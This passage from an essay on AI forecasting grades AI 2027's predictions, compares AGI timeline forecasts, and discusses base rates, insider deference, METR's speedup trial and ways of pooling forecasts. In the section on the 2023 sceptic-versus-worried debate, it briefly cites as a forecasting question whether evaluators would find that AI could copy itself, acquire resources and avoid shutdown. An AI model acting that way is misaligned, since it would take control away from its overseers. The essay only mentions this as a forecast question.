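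Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most people, Todd included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They deserve some credit, since this contradicts the idea that forecasters underestimate everything to do with AI. But it was a safe prediction, and "no change" was also hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. Todd made this forecast while thinking there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so its accuracy isn't evidence that people with later AGI dates are better forecasters.

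The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. The AI 2027 team made the same mistake, which Lifland and colleagues described as the biggest error among their numerical predictions. They suspected that they had chosen a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

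### How AI 2027 has done

AI 2027 contains enough numbers and dates for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measure had moved with its pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that to about 75% in a preliminary update in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

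The table compares some of the predictions with what happened.

| | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
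| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at first and then far ahead. By September, Anthropic's revenue was above the $55 billion that AI 2027 gives for the end of 2026. The clearest early miss was on SWE-bench, where AI 2027 predicted a 13-point rise from 72% but the score rose only 2.5 points.

The overall pace depends a lot on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these predictions mattered less than direct measures of ability, so they grouped all 15 by type and averaged the groups, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

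That choice moves the start of the takeoff by about seven months. AI 2027 came out 21 months before the start of 2027, the year of its takeoff, in which AI goes from automating code to superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff begins at the end of 2027. At 84%, they become 25, and it begins in about May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the 65% date to mid-2028.

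The later rise to 70–90% may partly reflect a change in what they counted. By August they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one, which was far off. But they had also dropped some predictions about computing power that were probably nearly on schedule, so the net effect is hard to guess.

Much of AI 2027's narrative has been accurate so far. In 2025, AI agents arrived as clumsy personal assistants that few people used, while coding agents became far more useful. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", also fits events well. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", has been less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes a major push for computing power, but Lifland and colleagues thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario was closer on the gap between the US and China, putting China's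 best models about six months behind, compared with about four months on Lifland and colleagues' best measure. They also conceded that real companies had not reached the level of security that the fictional company OpenBrain has by then.

The authors are grading their own work, and some of the predictions were easy. They acknowledged that the scenario's account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true at publication. Predicting mid-2025 in April 2025 was also not very hard, so the SWE-bench miss is more embarrassing and the successes from that summer are less impressive.

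The time horizon is a harder test, and AI 2027 is doing worse on it than the February grading suggested. In February the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. But in the same run, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, which is 20 times the six hours Todd expected. Starting from 15 minutes in early 2025, reaching 120 hours takes about nine doublings, while reaching six hours takes between four and five. If Todd is right, progress will be behind the scenario's schedule, but not necessarily half as fast, because each doubling in the model takes less time than the last.

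### The research speedup

One critic objected that the 65% average hid the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. Everything AI 2027 predicts for 2027 depends on this speedup. In the February grading, the speedup had grown at 17% of the predicted pace, much slower than the benchmarks and data centres that raised the average.

The authors replied that the 17% exaggerates the problem. When they wrote AI 2027, METR had not yet published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use early-2025 AI tools. After seeing it, the authors lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. If they had expected the speedup to rise from 1.3x to 1.5x in a year, and it actually rose from 1.1x to 1.3x, it would have grown by the expected amount but shown no progress when measured from the original starting point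 of 1.3x.

This fairly explains the low grade, but the scenario is still behind schedule. The AI Futures Project said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, a delay of more than half a year on the most important measure.

The authors also said they wished they had better estimates of the speedup. By the time of the February grading, they had METR's trial, which found a slowdown, and a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff put their median coding speedup at 2x. A reader of the grading noted that individual estimates in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment of Anthropic as putting the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Their estimate of where the speedup stood relative to AI 2027 had therefore shifted by about a year in much less than a year.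 Either AI's contribution grew extremely fast in 2026 or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong, and the published data can't rule out either explanation.

### What the misses imply for AGI dates

There are far fewer independent results than questions, because a model that is better at coding tends to be better at hacking and maths too. Epoch AI noted that scores on the five benchmarks in its review rise together. Most of the underestimates since 2025 occurred because the faster trend since 2024 continued. A forecaster would therefore look good or bad on nearly every question depending on whether they expected it to continue.

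Even so, the misses should make us less confident in late AGI dates, at least where those dates rest on slow progress in software. Take the LEAP experts, who in April and May 2026 expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2030 and AGI in 2050. If Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 is about right, AI might reach eight hours by spring 2027, roughly three years early. An expert could respond in two quite different ways:

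- The first stretch went faster, but the rest will take as long as expected. AGI moves three years earlier, to 2047.
- The first stretch took one year instead of four, so the rest will also take a quarter of the time. The 24 years to AGI become six, and the date moves to 2032.

Neither response leads to a forecast of 2027. The first makes sense for someone who thinks the hard part of AGI has little to do with the tasks METR measures, and the second for someone who simply underestimated the rate of progress.

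Some forecasters who expect AGI late have little reason to change their dates, because they never expected benchmark scores to rise slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland disagree mostly about whether high scores mean that AGI is close. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast slightly lower scores than those who expected it sooner. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance, so the survey gives no reason to prefer the group with earlier dates.

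The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a similar distinction, writing that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought its results mostly supported this, except for revenue. That exception is a big one, because customers would not have increased their spending nearly fivefold in a year if AI were useful mainly for passing tests. But revenue of $100 billion is tiny compared with the world economy, and AI could earn that much by helping people at work without being able to replace them.

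AI 2027's good record on 2025 and 2026 is also weaker support for its 2027 dates than it seems, because the scenario mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026. A forecaster who expected the superhuman coder in the early 2030s could have written nearly the same chapters. The forecasts diverge at the point where AI starts to drive its own progress, and most of the graded predictions have no bearing on that. Lifland and Kokotajlo said in February that, even by the end of 2026, it would probably be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

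The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030 and will test the superforecasters more directly. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters put the chance at 1%.

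## Base rates, deference and the weight given to lab insiders

People who see the same benchmark scores can date AGI decades apart because they start from different assumptions and trust different people. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and move away from it only when the evidence is strong. People who expect AGI sooner put more weight on recent trends and on reports from inside AI companies.

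### The case for starting from history

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon have a bad record. According to Hadshar, one team in the 2022 tournament wrote that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years without allowing for the difficulties. Another team cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which it considered too optimistic. A third added that earlier approaches to machine learning had also improved quickly and then hit a limit. Progress along an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, so rapid progress doesn't show how far away the limit is.

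*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a related argument about adoption from forecasters sceptical of AI risk. They argued that people keep using old tools out of habit or because the tools still work, so new technology replaces them more slowly than enthusiasts expect. One sceptic argued in 2023 that anything widely available by 2030 should already have a consumer market, as virtual reality did and robots with human-level skills did not. Others expected a long tail of important tasks that AI could not do, as had happened with self-driving cars.

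This argument works well for jobs and economic growth, where forecasters who expected little change by now have been right. It matters much less for the superhuman coder, because only one company has to build it and that company's engineers would be the first to use it.

The sceptics also distrusted long chains of reasoning. If a scenario needs five things to happen and each has an 80% chance, the scenario has a 33% chance. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but in AI 2027 they are closely linked, since an AI that automates coding early makes early automation of research more likely. If the steps were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 80%. Late forecasts also depend on several conditions, since AGI would take until 2050 only if bigger models, new training methods and AI's help with research all fell short of expectations for more than twenty years.

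### Choosing the comparison

A base rate depends on what one counts. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not happened in n attempts has a chance of m ÷ (n + m + 1) of happening within the next m attempts. AI research has gone 70 years without producing AGI, counting from the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or 12%, and the chance of AGI by a given year reaches 50% in 2097.

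The same rule applied to research effort instead of years puts the chance of AGI at 50% roughly when the total effort ever spent on AI has doubled. If that total grows by 10% a year, it doubles in a little over seven years, which puts the median in 2034. If it grows by 30% a year, the median is 2029. Together with the estimate based on years, these medians span 68 years, although all three calculations start from the same fact, that nobody has built AGI yet.

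Published estimates differ in a similar way. One tournament team quoted the writer Holden Karnofsky's comparison of several methods for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. A method that starts from base rates gave a 20% chance by 2100, while Cotra's model of computing power gave 80%.

The sceptics and the worried experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' study agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would go extinct, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried experts thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something smarter, since many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

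AI forecasts have a poor record, but whether that record suggests today's forecasts are too early or too late depends on the period. Forecasts from the last century tended to be too early, while those from the last four years tended to be too late. In 2022, for example, AI researchers thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they changed that to 2025, though 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it in 2023.

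Extending a measured trend is also a base-rate method, but it uses the history of the quantity itself instead of the history of other technologies. METR's time horizon has grown for about seven years without stalling, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of an eighth such year at 8 in 9. In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend was hard to beat on short-run questions.

Superforecasters can accept a steep trend in AI performance and still give a late date for AGI, because the inference from the trend to AGI is the weak point in the argument. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a LEAP survey from early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028, two years before the experts' date. But many of the people who gave early dates added that the win would mean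 little, partly because so many of the test's questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement.

That position is reasonable, though even their date for the test looks late. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September. Some experts Alexander consulted doubted that there was an anomaly. Good forecasters who all misjudged one trend would also err repeatedly in the same direction, so the misses don't prove that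 the methods fail.

### Eight weeks of argument

If the two sides disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in discussion with eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. They argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

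The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to the larger change. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the growing political response to AI. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining disagreement, because each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side would have.

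The participants and researchers also came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

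The study was about catastrophe, but it also found a disagreement about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. The highest answer among the sceptics was below the lowest in the worried group. As with LEAP and AI 2027, much of the dispute was about how quickly other changes follow once AI is very capable.

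Neither group put much trust in the other's experts. The worried group would have become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not have changed their forecasts at all. The sceptics would have learned most from other superforecasters becoming concerned.

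In theory, disagreement like this should not last, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start from the same prior probabilities and know each other's current probabilities. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. A base rate is a prior, so two people who choose different comparisons start from different priors, and Aumann's proof does not apply to them.

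Such stalemates are also common outside AI. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies together, while participants in the AI debate were mostly limited to exchanging arguments.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on long theoretical arguments because they have no precedent to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that an argument that doesn't persuade skilled forecasters is probably weak. That reply would be more convincing if superforecasters had a better record on AI.

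### What company staff can see

People inside AI companies see new models first. According to the notes in *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Insiders also know which experiments failed and how much computing power their company plans to use. 80,000 Hours counts company leaders among the people who have been most right about recent progress, though they were too optimistic.

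Advance knowledge of new models helps lab insiders less the further ahead they forecast. Six weeks' notice of a model is valuable for a forecast about next spring but nearly useless for one about 2045.

Todd found that leaders' six-month predictions came true in six to 18 months. This suggests allowing for delay in their AGI forecasts too, either as a multiple of the predicted time or as a fixed number of months. At the start of 2025, company leaders were saying that AGI would take two to five years. If it can take up to three times as long as they say, the range runs from 2027 to 2040. If it can be at most a year late, the range ends in 2031. 80,000 Hours guesses that leaders are wrong "maybe only by a few years", which is closer to the second method.

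The usual objection to deferring to lab insiders is that AI companies raise money by promising powerful AI soon. Self-selection may matter more, because it affects honest people too. Suppose a thousand researchers have the same evidence, and their dates for AGI range from 2028 to 2060. If the fifty with the earliest dates take jobs at AI companies, the staff there will expect AGI many years earlier than the other researchers do, despite having no extra evidence. Working with colleagues who agree with them will then probably make them more confident.

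Commercial motives do not always favour early dates, though. Anthropic has a reason not to report too readily that the pace of progress has doubled, because that could cross the threshold in its safety policy. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, has a motive to play down forecasting by AI.

### Anthropic's fourfold speedup and METR's 4%

Insiders' reports and outside measurements differ on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the survey behind Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, technical staff reported an average speedup of 4x. A METR trial that ended shortly before measured 1.04x to 1.2x.

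METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 4% less time among 47 new recruits and 18% less (about 1.2 times as fast) among ten developers from an earlier trial. Both confidence intervals included no speedup.

METR thought these figures were probably too low. Some of the most enthusiastic AI users refused to take part, and 30–50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

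To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI cuts some of them to two hours, and the developer keeps those out of the trial. On the rest, AI saves 4% of the time. If the developer holds back one task, the true speedup across all ten is 1.14x instead of the measured 1.04x. If they hold back three, it is 1.42x. A 4x speedup would require holding back nine of the ten, but METR thought that selection affected only a minority of tasks. The trial could therefore have missed a large speedup, but probably not a fourfold one among the developers who took part.

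The survey has problems of its own. METR's earlier trial had shown that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable, and Anthropic's survey for its previous model had only 16 respondents. The meaning of 4x is also unclear. Redwood Research considered a demanding interpretation, in which Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did all their work four times as fast. Some respondents may have meant only that they wrote code four times as fast. If coding takes up 40% of someone's week, doing it four times as fast cuts the time needed for the week's work by 30%, a speedup of about 1.4x.

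The two groups also had different tools, since METR's developers were working from August 2025 with the AI then on sale and Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos. Both figures could therefore be roughly right about what they measured. Anyone who wants a single number for Anthropic has to choose one between the two, largely by judgement, as Kokotajlo did with 2x.

### Counting one source several times

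Someone who trusts neither group completely can combine their forecasts. Suppose insiders give some milestone a 60% chance by 2028 and a panel gives it 10%. With equal weights, there are two common ways to pool them:

- Average the probabilities: (60 + 10) ÷ 2 = 35%.
- Take the geometric mean of the odds: 60% is odds of 1.5 and 10% is odds of 0.111. The square root of 1.5 × 0.111 is 0.408, and odds of 0.408 are a probability of 29%.

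The second result is lower because this method gives confident forecasts more influence, and 10% is a more confident forecast than 60%. The method also handles new evidence consistently. If both forecasters see evidence that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which is not true of averaged probabilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean to combine forecasts from pairs of participants. For one pair, who gave 15% and 31.5% on the METR question, it gives 22%, almost the same as the simple average. The choice of method matters much more when forecasts are far apart. The groups' final medians for catastrophe, 0.12% and 20%, have a simple average of 10% but a geometric mean of 1.7%. The geometric mean also lets one extremely confident person almost override everyone else. One sceptic gave 0.0000001%, which comes to about 0.002% when pooled this way with a worried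 participant's 30%.

Now suppose the outsider has heard from three insiders who all say 60%, and gives each the same weight as the panel.

| | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders count as one forecaster | 35% | 29% |
| Insiders count as three forecasters | 47.5% | 44% |

The outsider's increase of 12 to 15 points is justified if the three reached 60% from separate evidence, but it is a mistake if they all based it on the same internal memo, because the outsider has then counted that memo three times.

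In most real cases, forecasters' errors are partly correlated. If n equally accurate forecasters make errors with a correlation of r, they count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, three insiders count as 1.15, and the pooled forecasts become 37% and 31%. A panel of hundreds also counts as fewer independent forecasters than it has members, because they mostly follow the same news.

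Published forecasts of AGI overlap a lot in the evidence they use. In the 2022 tournament, one team cited Cotra, Karnofsky, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey on a single question. But Karnofsky's figures drew on Cotra's model and on expert surveys, and Metaculus forecasters could read all of them. In November 2026, Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project's six-author update all drew strong conclusions from METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the conclusions of these eight people rest largely on the same piece of evidence.

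Deference makes the overlap harder to see. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding uplift, for example, was partly a concession to colleagues with slower estimates. Such concessions are sensible for a forecaster who wants to be right, but they can lead anyone who pools the forecasts to count the colleagues' views twice. Suppose a colleague estimated 6.5 months, staff surveys suggested 3.5, and Kokotajlo took the midpoint. A reader who averages Kokotajlo's 5 with the colleague's 6.5 gets 5.75, and has unknowingly given the colleague's view three-quarters of the weight. Forecasters could prevent this by also publishing the number they would have given before listening to anyone else.

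### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment reveal little by themselves about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, because Anthropic would want to hide details of that research from competitors whether the speedup was large or small. Outsiders have to rely on the word of the people who saw the redacted material.

An endorsement from assessors should move an outsider less when the evidence was hard to interpret. Suppose an outsider gives a claim a 20% chance, and assessors would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Their endorsement multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance to 50%. Now suppose there is also an even chance that the evidence was too ambiguous to tell, in which case assessors would endorse the claim half the time whether or not it was true. Overall, they would then endorse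 it 65% of the time if it were true and 35% of the time if it were false, so their endorsement raises the chance only to 32%. METR found much of the redacted material ambiguous, so the second calculation is probably closer to the real situation.

A single probability also doesn't show how much of it depends on unseen evidence. An outsider who says "50%" sounds the same as a forecaster with years of good public data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the evidence for an AI risk separately from the evidence against it, and the same approach works for dates. An outsider might decide that the evidence gives 30% support to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and 30% to a later date, and leave the other 40% unassigned because it depends on material that only Anthropic and METR have seen. The early date then has a "belief" of 30% and a "plausibility"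 of 70%, which is the 30% plus the unassigned 40%.

Outsiders can also watch for effects that a company cannot redact. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and the effect compounds, its released models should improve faster and faster during 2027, and companies with weaker AI assistants should fall behind. But if the early dates are right, waiting for that confirmation would use up most of the time left to prepare. 80,000 Hours compares the choice to flying on a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The passengers have good reason to act before the experts agree.
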